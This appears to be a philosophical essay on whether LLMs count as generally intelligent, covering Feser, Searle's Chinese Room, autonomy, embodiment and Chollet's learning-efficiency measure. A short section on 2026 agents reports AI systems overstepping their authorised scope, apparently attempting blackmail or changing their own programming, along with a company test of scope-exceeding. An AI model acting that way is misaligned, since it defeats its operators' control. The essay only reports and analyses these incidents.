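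A definition can be based on the wrong feature even if it applies to exactly the right things. Suppose that all human beings can laugh and no other animal can. "An animal that can laugh" would apply to every human and nothing else, but it wouldn't explain what a human being is. If we discovered aliens that could laugh, the definition would wrongly count them as human.

According to Feser, abilities in mathematics, language and science are proper accidents of intelligence. Its essence has to do with three connected capacities: forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and working out what follows logically from those propositions. To follow the proof that there is no largest prime number, for example, you need to have the concept of a prime number, use it in claims such as "this number has a prime factor", and see that one claim follows from others. You can do this piece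 of mathematics because you have the three capacities.

Feser points out that immaturity or brain damage can prevent an intelligent person from doing mathematics or speaking. But a reader of his blog noted that they can also prevent reasoning. A newborn baby can't draw a conclusion from two premises. Feser could say that she has the capacity to reason but can't use it yet. In that sense, though, she also has a capacity for mathematics. So these cases don't show that reasoning is part of the essence of intelligence while mathematics isn't. Feser's better reason is that the three capacities explain the other abilities. This seems right for mathematics but is less clear for language, because philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone could think in abstract propositions without already having a language.

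Chen and colleagues could accept much of this. They could say that the three capacities are among the cognitive abilities they had in mind, and that success in mathematics and science is evidence of these capacities. Feser complains that they don't say how far something can differ from us and still be intelligent, so someone could use their wording to argue that a stone is intelligent. This is unfair, because a stone has no breadth or depth of ability. Feser's three capacities don't obviously exclude LLMs, since LLMs produce arguments and some are good. To exclude LLMs, he has to show that they only imitate reasoning.

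### The stage magicians

Feser supports this with an analogy. Entertainers such as Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and illusion, which can produce only the appearance of magic. When we see a baffling trick, we don't compare the hypothesis that they have supernatural powers with the hypothesis that they don't, and find that the evidence favours the second. We already know that their methods aren't the kind that could produce magic. Feser thinks the same is true of AI, so he rejects the assumption, which Maudlin shares with Chen and colleagues, that the dispute is about the best explanation of the evidence. His argument is roughly this:

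1. Some methods can produce only the appearance of a thing, however well they work.
2. If something comes entirely from such methods, it is only an appearance.
3. The methods that computers use, including machine learning, can produce only the appearance of intelligence.
4. So computers are not intelligent, whatever they do.

Feser defends the third step by saying that computers respond to the physical features of symbols, not their meanings. People usually use the word "love" to express the concept, so a program that tracks the word will usually produce text that fits the concept. But a tennis umpire uses the word to mean zero, and a poem can be about love without using the word. Feser thinks this is why programs sometimes make mistakes, and that more data only makes the illusion more convincing. Mind Matters' *If Computers Are Intelligent, Climbing a Tree Is Flying* (2019) reports a similar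 comparison from Feser's review of a book by Gary Smith, the statistician who asked models to label a possum. Climbing a tree gets you off the ground, but getting better at climbing doesn't bring you closer to flying.

Feser also says that computer architectures are designed only to mimic, but a maker's intentions don't settle what a product does. Suppose a theatre asks a carpenter for a fake clock that shows the right time throughout a three-hour play, and he finds that the easiest way is to put a clock mechanism inside. He intended to make a fake, but he has made a clock. A maker can also intend to make the real thing and fail, as everyone who designed a perpetual motion machine did. If intentions did settle the matter, the many AI developers who say they are trying to build real intelligence would count against Feser's argument.

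Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, makes a related argument in his essay for Tech Policy Press. He describes an LLM as a system that engineers designed "for the explicit task of deceiving functionalists", and says it is circular to build a system with the same tests that we use to judge it. The objection has some force, because if a teacher spends a year drilling a class on one exam paper, the marks on that paper tell us little about what the class knows. But engineers also design bridges to carry a certain load and then test them with that load, and a bridge that passes can carry it. Using the same test to design and judge a system is a problem only when the test measures a sign of what we care about and the designers can produce the sign without the thing itself. Salvaggio's argument is therefore stronger when the evidence of intelligence is friendly conversation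 than when it is mathematical proofs, because it's hard to see how a proof could be merely apparent if every step were valid.

Feser's argument therefore has to depend on methods, which makes magic a misleading comparison. Magic by definition doesn't work by ordinary means, so discovering an ordinary method behind a trick shows that it wasn't magic. Most things aren't like this. Learning that a cake consists of flour, eggs and sugar doesn't show that it is an imitation cake. Intelligence would be like magic in this respect only if no ordinary physical process could produce it. Feser believes this, but the functionalists he is arguing against don't. The analogy illustrates the third step of his argument but assumes that the step is true, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

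The claim that evidence has no role is also too strong. If Teller floated for an hour above an empty field while physicists checked for wires, we would start to wonder whether we knew how he was doing it. It is a conceptual truth that sleight of hand isn't magic, but we need evidence to know that a performer used only sleight of hand. Similarly, Feser needs a further argument that computers can only mimic intelligence.

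### The Chinese Room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) contains the most famous argument of this kind. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was attacking what he called *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to *weak AI*, which only uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle's immediate target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. If you ask whether he ate the hamburger, you expect the answer "no", although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could answer such questions because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said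 that it understood the story.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English that tell him which characters to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and he can follow them by looking only at the characters' shapes. He doesn't know that the characters coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English equally well, but he understands only the English.

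His argument has four steps:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle explains this by distinguishing *syntax*, the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, from *semantics*, what the symbols mean. A program specifies only what to do with the symbols. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?", a computer will print "4", but according to Searle it does not know that "4" means 4, or that it means anything.

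Searle's argument goes further than Block's lookup table. A functionalist can dismiss the table because it lacks the right inner organisation, but Searle argues that no program, however complex, would be enough. If he is right, Chen and colleagues can't avoid the problem just by making their definition require inner organisation that a program could specify.

### Does the room understand?

Many people reply that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He concludes that the system couldn't understand it either, because it would be just a part of him.

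This conclusion doesn't follow. A part of you could understand something that you don't. In Block's story about the tiny beings whose ships make up your body, the pilots know how to fly those ships, but you don't. *The Chinese Room Argument*, David Cole's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar case that he invented in 1984. Each of Cole's neurons is conscious, and the neurons doubt that squirting chemicals at one another could produce somebody who understands English, but they are wrong, since Cole understands it. So Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that the system he is running is ignorant of it too.

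Searle has a good answer, though, to a stronger version of this reply, which claims that the system *does* understand Chinese. He says this begs the question, because the only reason to believe it is that the system has the right program and gives the right answers, and he is asking whether these are enough. He adds that his stomach could also be said to process information, and we don't conclude that it understands anything. The systems reply shows a gap in his argument, but it doesn't show that the system understands.

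The system is also hard to imagine properly. To produce one token, a model the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its 405 billion parameters. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need about 26,000 years per token. So when we picture a man with a rule book and find it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese, we are picturing something far simpler than an LLM. This doesn't refute Searle, because speed isn't part of his argument.

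Another group of critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could connect the symbol for "hamburger" to actual hamburgers. Searle replies that this admits that understanding is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. As before, he assumes that if he doesn't understand, the robot doesn't. His first point, that the robot adds something to the program, is stronger. Harnad (2005), in *Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, concludes from the argument that cognition can't be *just* computation, which leaves open whether computation together with something else could be enough.

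Searle even considers a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man running it by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards our brains as machines, and he says it is an empirical question whether Martians with different chemistry could think too. But although he denies that an LLM could understand anything just by running a program, he doesn't say what the brain's power is or how to test whether another physical system has it.

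One of the replies Searle discusses also makes Chen and colleagues' comparison with how we judge other people. He answers that his question is what we attribute to people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He agrees that it would be rational to believe a robot had a mind if it behaved just like us and we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would give up this belief if we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. This is close to Maudlin's view of LLMs, except that Maudlin treats what we know about a machine's origins as evidence to weigh, while Searle thinks no program could be enough for a mind.

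### Intelligence without understanding?

Searle's Chinese Room argument is about understanding, but the Comment's conclusion is about intelligence. Whether the argument counts against that conclusion depends on how understanding and intelligence are related.

People often use "understanding" for a kind of ability. A student understands fractions if she can use them in unfamiliar problems, explain why a method works, and notice when an answer can't be right. A student who has only memorised the steps can't do these things. Intelligence seems to require understanding in this sense, and a definition should include it. The Comment's definition may already include it by requiring depth, since Chen and colleagues say that superficial engagement isn't enough. Searle's argument doesn't show that a program couldn't have this kind of understanding, because his room can answer unfamiliar questions and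 explain its answers.

Searle means instead that the symbols have to mean something to whoever is using them. It isn't obvious that intelligence requires this. Suppose the people outside the room hand in an unsolved problem in physics, and after a very long time the correct solution comes out. Searle didn't solve it, and suppose the people who wrote the rules couldn't have solved it either. Some people would say the room had solved the problem intelligently without understanding it. Others would say that without understanding there was no intelligence, only a process that happened to end in a solution. Feser thinks intelligence without understanding is impossible, because forming a concept already involves grasping what it is a concept of.

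Consciousness, which means having experiences such as feeling pain or seeing red, is different again. Searle later restated his conclusion as a claim about consciousness and *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Manhattan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone could think that a program produces understanding without consciousness, or that a robot has a dog's level of consciousness without understanding any language.

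A definition of intelligence shouldn't require consciousness, at least not without a further argument. A mouse in pain is conscious but not especially intelligent. People sometimes go to bed with a problem unsolved and wake up with the answer, and we still call the solution intelligent, even though they weren't conscious of working it out. Perhaps, for some deeper reason, only conscious beings can be intelligent, but that would be a discovery about intelligence and not part of what the word means.

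This also weakens the Chinese Room as an objection to the Comment. We are sure that Searle doesn't understand Chinese because he tells us that the characters mean nothing to him. His report is very good evidence if all understanding has to be conscious, but if some understanding is unconscious, he might contain a system that understands Chinese without his being aware of it. The argument is therefore most convincing when it is about conscious understanding, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that LLMs have that when they call them intelligent.

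### When a simulation is the real thing

Searle thinks proponents of strong AI confuse simulating something with duplicating it. A computer simulation of a fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulation of a rainstorm won't leave anyone drenched. He sees no reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

The best functionalist reply is that whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what is being simulated. Rain is water falling from clouds, so a pattern of electric currents can't be rain. But a program that simulates a person multiplying 17 by 24 gets 408, which is the real answer, so it seems to have multiplied the numbers rather than just represented someone multiplying them.

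| Activity | What it requires | Is a good enough simulation an instance? |
|---|---|---|
| Raining | Water falling from clouds | No |
| Photosynthesis | Making sugar with the energy of light | No |
| Calculating | Working out the right result from the numbers | Yes, on the usual view |
| Playing chess | Choosing legal moves, and perhaps wanting to win | Probably |
| Consoling a friend | Comforting words, and perhaps somebody who cares | Disputed |

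Searle says that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", to warn that a machine can have a human ability without a mind. But a functionalist can use the example against him. If a machine can really calculate without understanding numbers, perhaps it can really reason without understanding in Searle's sense. The Comment's definition requires only abilities.

Salvaggio makes a similar concession. He thinks we should say that an LLM behaves *as if* it knows the law, not that it knows the law. But he admits that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes, because the code either runs or it doesn't. He contrasts this with consoling a lonely person or writing about police brutality, where the words are supposed to convey something the writer has felt or knows. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't help him much against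 the Comment. Mathematics, science and much practical reasoning are more like coding than consoling somebody, since the validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on what its author felt.

A 1961 short story by Anatoly Mickevich shows why people resist this reply. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. The students did produce a translation that anyone who reads Russian could use, but we hesitate to say that anybody, or anything, in the stadium understood the Portuguese sentence.

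So the functionalist still has to show that intelligence is more like calculating than like rain. In a parable on Read the Sequences, a collection of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, people find machine arithmetic as mysterious as we find machine intelligence. Their difficulty comes from their own confusion, not from anything special about arithmetic. Something can therefore seem impossible for a machine just because we don't know how it works. But the parable assumes that thinking will turn out to be like arithmetic, so it gives us no reason to believe that thinking is.

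Even if the reply succeeds, it has two limits. First, a calculator that looks up every answer doesn't calculate, so a good enough simulation has to copy something about the process as well as the results. Second, the reply could hold for reasoning without holding for consciousness. Reichert says in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness* that it is far from obvious whether a simulated brain would have experiences. The rainstorm comparison doesn't settle this, because we first have to know whether experience is more like rain or more like calculation.

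### What would show that a system has Feser's three capacities?

If we treat Feser's capacities as things a system can do, we can test for them. We could test whether someone has the concept of betrayal by asking her to pick out the betrayals in stories that never use the word, including one in which a friend breaks a promise for a good reason. We could check whether she can combine concepts by asking how "the dog bit the man" differs from "the man bit the dog". We could test her reasoning with made-up words: if all blicks are daxes and no dax is red, she should be able to conclude that no blick is red.

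Good answers would be evidence of the capacities, though not proof. Failures would need careful interpretation, since people make mistakes in logic too, especially when a valid argument has a conclusion they don't believe. We would learn more from seeing whether a system can correct its mistakes and apply the correction elsewhere. Rapaport counts inference and belief revision among the features he expects of intelligence. He says LLMs only seem to have them, because they have no separate reasoning module and so can infer a falsehood as easily as a truth. But he also holds that a system's inner workings matter only if its output falls short. By that standard, the missing module is a problem only to the extent that the inferences go wrong.

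We could also ask the system to explain itself. Turing imagined an interrogator asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replying that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Rapaport warns that the system may make up such an explanation afterwards, but notes that people may do the same. Looking inside the system can help. For example, Claude used features for Texas to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", which is some evidence that it was using a concept.

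None of this would persuade Feser. He would say that a system that passed every test had only given a better performance, and that the features inside it were more symbols without meaning. So "concept" in his definition has to refer to a state that really is about betrayal, not just to whatever lets a system sort stories correctly and draw the right conclusions. To decide whether an LLM has such a state, we need a theory of what makes a state about something.

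Some philosophers think that a state's meaning comes from its role in reasoning, so that a state is about betrayal if it connects in the right ways with states about trust, promises and harm. An LLM could plausibly have states like this. Others think that meaning depends on causal links with the world. An LLM's links run mostly through what people have written, and it isn't clear whether such indirect links are enough.

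Feser himself holds that the symbols in a computer get their meaning entirely from us. In a passage that Mind Matters (2019) quotes, he considers a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. Apart from what its designers intend, he says, it is "just a bunch of sticks moving around", and the currents in an electronic computer are no different. If he is right, even a pocket calculator doesn't calculate by itself, and the functionalist's best example fails.

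Catholic Answers' *Can AI Become Just Like Man*, which borrows an example from Feser, says this is because anything purely physical is open to many interpretations. A puzzle Kripke published in 1982 shows how this might work. He invented a rule called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If a calculator has only ever received numbers below 57, everything it has done fits both rules. If we then typed in 60 and 70 and it displayed 5, we would still have to decide whether it was following "quus" correctly or adding incorrectly. We couldn't tell from its circuits unless we knew what they were supposed to do, and that seems to depend on the designers. When you add, by contrast, you surely mean "plus", so Feser concludes that your thought can't be purely physical.

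Kripke's puzzle was about people, though. He argued that nothing in your past sums, or in how you are disposed to answer, shows that you meant "plus". Feser concludes that people must have something that isn't physical. One could also conclude that meaning never required so much precision, or that something less mysterious provides it. A heart that stops pumping blood isn't doing what it's supposed to do, even though most biologists think nobody designed it. Perhaps evolution and learning can similarly determine what a brain is supposed to do, and perhaps training can do this for an LLM.

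A reader of Feser's blog posted a reply that he said Claude had written. According to the reply, a single neuron responds only to electrical and chemical signals and doesn't grasp the meaning of the thought it helps to produce, so if responding only to physical features rules out understanding, brains shouldn't understand anything either. Another reader answered that Feser would agree, because this is why his tradition thinks the intellect is immaterial. That answer is consistent, but it makes Feser's case against LLMs depend on a view of the human mind that most functionalists reject. Searle avoids relying on that view by saying that brains have the power to produce understanding, but he can't tell us how to recognise that power in anything else.

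Even if the intellect is immaterial, that doesn't quite rule out a machine having one. Two other readers, who share much of Feser's outlook, thought that God could give a machine a rational soul if he wanted to, though they didn't say how anyone could tell whether he had.

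## Must general intelligence include goals, a body or learning?

Some critics would narrow the definition by adding conditions that are easier to check than an immaterial intellect. They say a generally intelligent system must form its own goals, or have a body, or be able to learn. Healthy adults meet all three conditions, so we can't tell by starting from human beings, as the Comment does, whether these things are part of intelligence or only accompany it in us.

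Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues separate what intelligence requires from what people have only because of evolution. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, uses almost the same test, and keeps a requirement only if every general intelligence would need it. He lists twenty-three requirements, including embodiment, goals that come from within, and learning that builds on earlier learning, though he examines only embodiment in depth and treats the other two as candidates. He and Chen's group reach opposite conclusions partly because, as Bakshi admits, human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone can study.

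A slightly better test is to look at people who lack one of the three. If someone loses it and remains as intelligent as before, intelligence doesn't require it. We can also ask whether a condition would exclude the lookup table. If it wouldn't, adding it doesn't fix the fault that critics found in the definition.

### The oracle that only answers

Chen and colleagues concede in their Comment that current LLMs "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do." Even coding agents, which use an LLM to write and repair software over many steps, typically act only when a user gives them a task. But Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They add that we shouldn't confuse intelligence with autonomy just because people have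 both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

Will Conner, who quoted this passage on Daily Nous, said that if a student had written it, he would press them for much more argument. He finds it plausible that any generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue those goals adaptively. He also points out that Chen and colleagues deny that autonomy is *constitutive* of intelligence, but their critics claim only that it is *necessary*. Something can be necessary for intelligence without being part of what intelligence is, just as a fish needs water to live in but that water is not part of the fish.

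Conner is right that the oracle doesn't settle much. Someone who thinks intelligence needs goals can deny that the oracle is intelligent, or say that we call it intelligent because we picture somebody behind it. A commenter on Leiter Reports made the second point, arguing that people believed the real oracle had divine purposes, so its silence between questions was a way of dealing with visitors rather than a lack of agency.

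Chen and colleagues could find better support in neurology than in a hypothetical oracle whose intelligence has to be stipulated. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three patients who had almost stopped doing anything unprompted after damage deep in the brain. The patients had normal intellectual capacities and little or no difficulty moving, and they became active when somebody prompted them. These cases suggest that a person can keep general intelligence while losing most of the tendency to act without prompting.

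### Having, choosing and starting

The word "autonomy" covers three things. A system *has* a goal if something inside it steers its behaviour towards a result, so that it tries another way when the first one fails. It *chooses* its goals if it decides what to aim at, and not only how to get there. It *starts* by itself if it acts without a prompt. An alarm clock starts by itself every morning, but that doesn't make it more intelligent. A conscript may pursue an objective with great ingenuity even though he would never have chosen it.

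| Case | Works towards a goal | Chooses its ultimate goals | Starts without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No |
| Alarm clock | No | No | Yes |
| The Comment's oracle | Perhaps, while answering | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, while the task lasts | No, though it sets subgoals | Seldom |
| Laplane's patients | Yes, when prompted | Unclear | Hardly ever |
| Healthy adult | Yes | Often | Yes |

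Of the three, goals have the strongest claim to be part of intelligence. Another commenter on Leiter Reports compared a painter with a child who happens to make the same movements. Only the painter shows skill, because she does one thing *in order to* achieve another. The commenter thought an AI agent could in principle do the same, and didn't think we had to decide first whether the agent was conscious.

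LLMs seem to have goals in this modest sense. When Claude prepared the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the line, the planned last word helped determine the words before it. A third commenter noted that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, set subgoals in that text and return to them after a dead end. The same commenter warned that the text may not faithfully reflect the underlying computation, but it becomes part of the model's input and helps direct what the model does next.

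### Can a system borrow its goals?

The commenter who discussed the oracle's divine purposes gave the fullest argument on Leiter Reports for requiring more than this. It goes roughly as follows:

1. We call a response intelligent only in relation to some goal that it serves.
2. The intelligence belongs to the system only if the goal is the system's own.
3. General intelligence includes competence in new, open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task.
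4. So a generally intelligent system must be able to generate goals and judge which are worth pursuing.

On this argument, an LLM is a very versatile tool. It offers a range of responses, and the general intelligence belongs to the user who chooses among them.

The second step is doubtful. In the Second World War, officers told codebreakers which messages to decipher. A codebreaker who found a clever way into a cipher came up with the idea herself, even though she was pursuing somebody else's goal. She may have made that goal her own, since she wanted to win the war and could have refused the work. But if she had been a prisoner who didn't care about the war and worked only to avoid punishment, her method would have been just as clever. Where a goal comes from seems to matter more to whether we praise or blame someone than to whether she is intelligent.

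The third step is stronger, because some situations don't come with a task. Somebody washed up on an island has to realise that finding water is more urgent than building a hut. Working this out takes intelligence, and a system that couldn't do it would have a serious gap. But a system could do it when asked. If the castaway had a radio and asked the oracle what to do first, the oracle would have to compare possible goals and rank them to answer well. The oracle lacks any wish to survive, or any tendency to act on its own ranking.

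This suggests dividing Conner's condition in two. The ability to judge what is worth doing in an unfamiliar situation plausibly belongs to general intelligence, and the Comment could count it as part of practical reasoning. Caring about the result and acting without being asked look more like motivation. Severe depression can take away nearly all of a person's interest in her own future, but we don't conclude that she has lost her general intelligence.

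Conner also says that, if his condition is right, LLMs are incapable *in principle* of general intelligence. That conclusion needs the extra premise that no LLM could form goals. The commenter who described subgoals thinks the lack of independent goals is "probably more like a product choice", since companies want their systems to be predictable. Researchers such as Cédric Colas already study "autotelic" agents, which set goals for themselves.

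Requiring goals wouldn't exclude the lookup table either, if we judged goals by behaviour. The robot version of Block's machine could announce a plan to learn the violin and stick to it for as long as its list lasted. To exclude it, we would have to define a goal as an inner state that guides many different actions, as Anna's belief about rain guided many different answers. The table would then fail because it lacks that inner organisation, which we could require without mentioning goals.

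### What agents did in 2026

The Comment's claim that agents typically wait for a user has become outdated since February 2026. Developers have built agents to work for longer without supervision, and *AI #188*, an issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, mentions an "always-on" agent that OpenAI built on its GPT-6 Astra model. Such an agent doesn't need a new request for every action, but someone still has to set it up and tell it what to look after. It is therefore more like an employee with standing instructions than a person who chooses her own goals.

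Some agents have also gone beyond what their operators authorised. On Daily Nous, a reader called Andrew asked whether AI systems showed agency when they apparently tried to blackmail users or change their own programming. Another reader replied that a chatbot that writes "Free me!" has only produced text like the text it learned from. That is a fair answer about a chatbot, but it is weaker for an agent that takes real steps in a computer network, because the agent has done more than produce text.

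After one such incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI normally adds, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test itself, and doing well on it doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

An agent that exceeds its scope has found a route that nobody gave it, which is evidence that it has goals and sets subgoals. But it may have broken the rules to finish the task it was given, so this isn't evidence that it chose its ultimate goal. The two scores also count against treating disobedience as a measure of intelligence. By that measure, Astra would be less intelligent than the other model, though OpenAI presents it as much more capable. A person who could break into an office and decides not to is also exercising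 agency.

Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this evidence. Johnson reports that they think growing autonomy doesn't make AI systems more intelligent, though it makes careful design and shared governance more urgent. If their critics rejected the claim that AGI has arrived mainly because LLMs only respond when prompted, they now have less reason to reject it, unless their objection was that LLMs don't choose their own ultimate goals.

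### The alien, the vat and Stephen Hawking

The Comment gives three examples against requiring a body. People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and likewise a brain that scientists kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence, and that people who demand a body show an "anthropocentric bias", because they demand it only of AI.

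Conner objects that no serious expert demands a *human* body, and that many consider some molluscs, such as octopuses, intelligent. He thinks the reason for requiring a body is that general intelligence involves receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it. He also complains that the examples switch between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". He adds that Hawking was an embodied human being who pursued his own projects with the help of technology, and was nothing like a brain in a vat.

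Each example proves less than it seems to. Hawking fell ill as a young man, after a childhood of walking, climbing and handling things, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement but not that it can develop without movement. Philosophers usually imagine the brain in the vat with a computer sending signals to its nerves, so it gets plenty of feedback. The alien also gets feedback, because it hears our replies. The examples refute the claim that an intelligent being must be able to move, but they don't refute Conner's condition.

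His condition doesn't require a body, however, because a body is only one means of finding out that you were wrong. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message, changes a line and tries again. That is feedback from an environment, even though the environment consists of files. An LLM that changes its answer after a user points out a mistake is also responding to feedback, at least until the conversation ends. The ability to correct mistakes in this way does seem to be part of intelligence, since something that lacked it would be stupid in an important way.

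Another argument for bodies is that understanding words depends on physical experience. Bakshi draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued that people build abstract ideas from physical experience. We speak of "grasping" a point, for example, because we first grasped objects. An LLM learns that "fire" goes with "heat" and "smoke", but it has never been near a fire. Bakshi thinks adding pictures doesn't help, because the model stores those as statistical patterns too.

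This is good evidence about how people acquire concepts, but weaker evidence about what every intelligence needs, which was the test Bakshi set himself. People who are blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue, and reason correctly with that knowledge, although they lack the experience of color that most people start with. They have other senses, so the example doesn't show that someone could do without experience altogether.

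A body may often contribute information rather than intelligence. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, said that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because they learn from written opinions, while judges sometimes decide for political or economic reasons that they leave out of those opinions. A reader replied that this was "ignorance, not unintelligence". Leiter answered that it made LLMs less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. The reader seems to be right, because a brilliant foreigner who had read every published opinion but never met a judge would make the same mistake. A system without a body may similarly be ignorant of things like how it feels to stub a toe.

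### Are motor tasks cognitive?

Daniel Story argues that the Comment is itself anthropocentric, an objection that is harder for Chen and colleagues to answer. Their informal definition requires the ability to do "almost all" human cognitive tasks. Story says the disembodied alien might be intelligent but wouldn't have AGI under this definition, because it has no motor control.

Driving through a crowded street involves perceiving, predicting and planning, so it would be odd for them to answer that movement isn't cognitive while calling chess a cognitive task. They could instead rely on the word "almost" and say that motor tasks are among the few that a system may lack. Whether motor tasks are few depends on how we count them, since cooking, nursing, carpentry and looking after a toddler could each be one task or many.

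Chen and colleagues' best answer is to drop the informal definition and rely on breadth and depth, which removes the inconsistency because it doesn't refer to human tasks. But a system can show at least some ability through a keyboard in every domain on Johnson's list, from mathematics to creative tasks. A list based on what octopuses can do would presumably include controlling eight arms. They need some reason for choosing their domains other than that LLMs can work in them.

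We can count the planning and judgement in a motor task as part of general intelligence and leave out the muscle control, for a reason the Comment doesn't spell out. A surgeon paralysed in an accident can no longer operate, but she still has the understanding that guided her skill. She can say where to cut, what might go wrong and what to do about it. On this view, an LLM would have to show that it understands physical situations, which is a fair demand, but it wouldn't need hands.

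A body wouldn't exclude the lookup table, since Block had already put his inside a robot.

### Two chess masters

A child learns a word from a few examples, while an LLM needs a vast amount of text. Chen and colleagues argue that slower learning doesn't necessarily mean less intelligence. They compare two equally good chess masters, one of whom took a year to reach that level and the other ten. Elisa Freschi, writing on Daily Nous, thought this underestimated the gap. She suggested that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas an LLM succeeds through the sheer quantity of data. David Duffy replied that nobody denies the gap, but that it may not make the two processes completely different in kind.

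Chen and colleagues are right that the two masters are equally good at chess, but if you had to guess which of them would learn Japanese faster or cope better in a new job, you would probably choose the one who took a year. The example shows that equal skill can come from unequal learning, but not that the two players are equally intelligent, as Chen and colleagues needed it to show.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, bases a definition on this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill at a task doesn't measure intelligence, he argues, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He offers the definition as a useful one for measuring progress in AI, not as the only correct one.

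Chollet also explains why chess impresses us in a person and not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet argues that the intelligence was in the researchers who created the program, and that people confuse that intelligence with what the program can do. This is his answer to the complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something.

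His formula is complicated, but what a single task contributes to the measure has roughly this form:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. *Priors* are what it knew about the task at the start, and *experience* is the relevant information it took in while learning. The full measure is a weighted average over many tasks. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a task of difficulty 12, both starting with priors of 2. One needs 4 units of experience and scores 12 ÷ (2 + 4), or 2. The other needs 22 units and scores 12 ÷ (2 + 22), or 0.5. The formula doesn't include years, so someone who took ten years because she had only one lesson a month could score as well as the one-year master.

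This definition deals with the lookup table much better than the other two conditions do. Every answer is in the table from the start, so it never acquires a skill. The robot version doesn't learn either. It would seem to improve, because its list includes clumsy first attempts at the violin followed by better ones, but its makers had already put the better performances in, so they count as priors. The definition rules out both versions without requiring neurons, consciousness or a particular inner design. To apply it, though, we need to know what the system contained before it began, so like Maudlin's view it makes a system's history relevant to what its behaviour shows.

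It also fits the five-year-old, who was hard to describe in terms of breadth and depth. She can't do much yet, but she learns new things quickly from very little experience.

### Is learning part of intelligence or a sign of it?

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our broad everyday notion reduces to it. The doubt is reasonable. An elderly historian may learn new software slowly and still see through a bad argument faster than anyone else in the room. Chollet would have to say that she has kept the products of her intelligence but lost some of the intelligence itself, whereas most of us would count seeing through the argument as intelligent too.

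General intelligence doesn't require learning in the sense of forming lasting memories. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form them after brain surgery in 1953, and he later scored above average on an intelligence test. He could still follow what somebody was telling him and work on a problem in front of him. LLMs are similar in that the numbers inside them normally stay fixed after training, but they can use what a user has just told them. Duffy, writing on Daily Nous, compared LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and didn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence.

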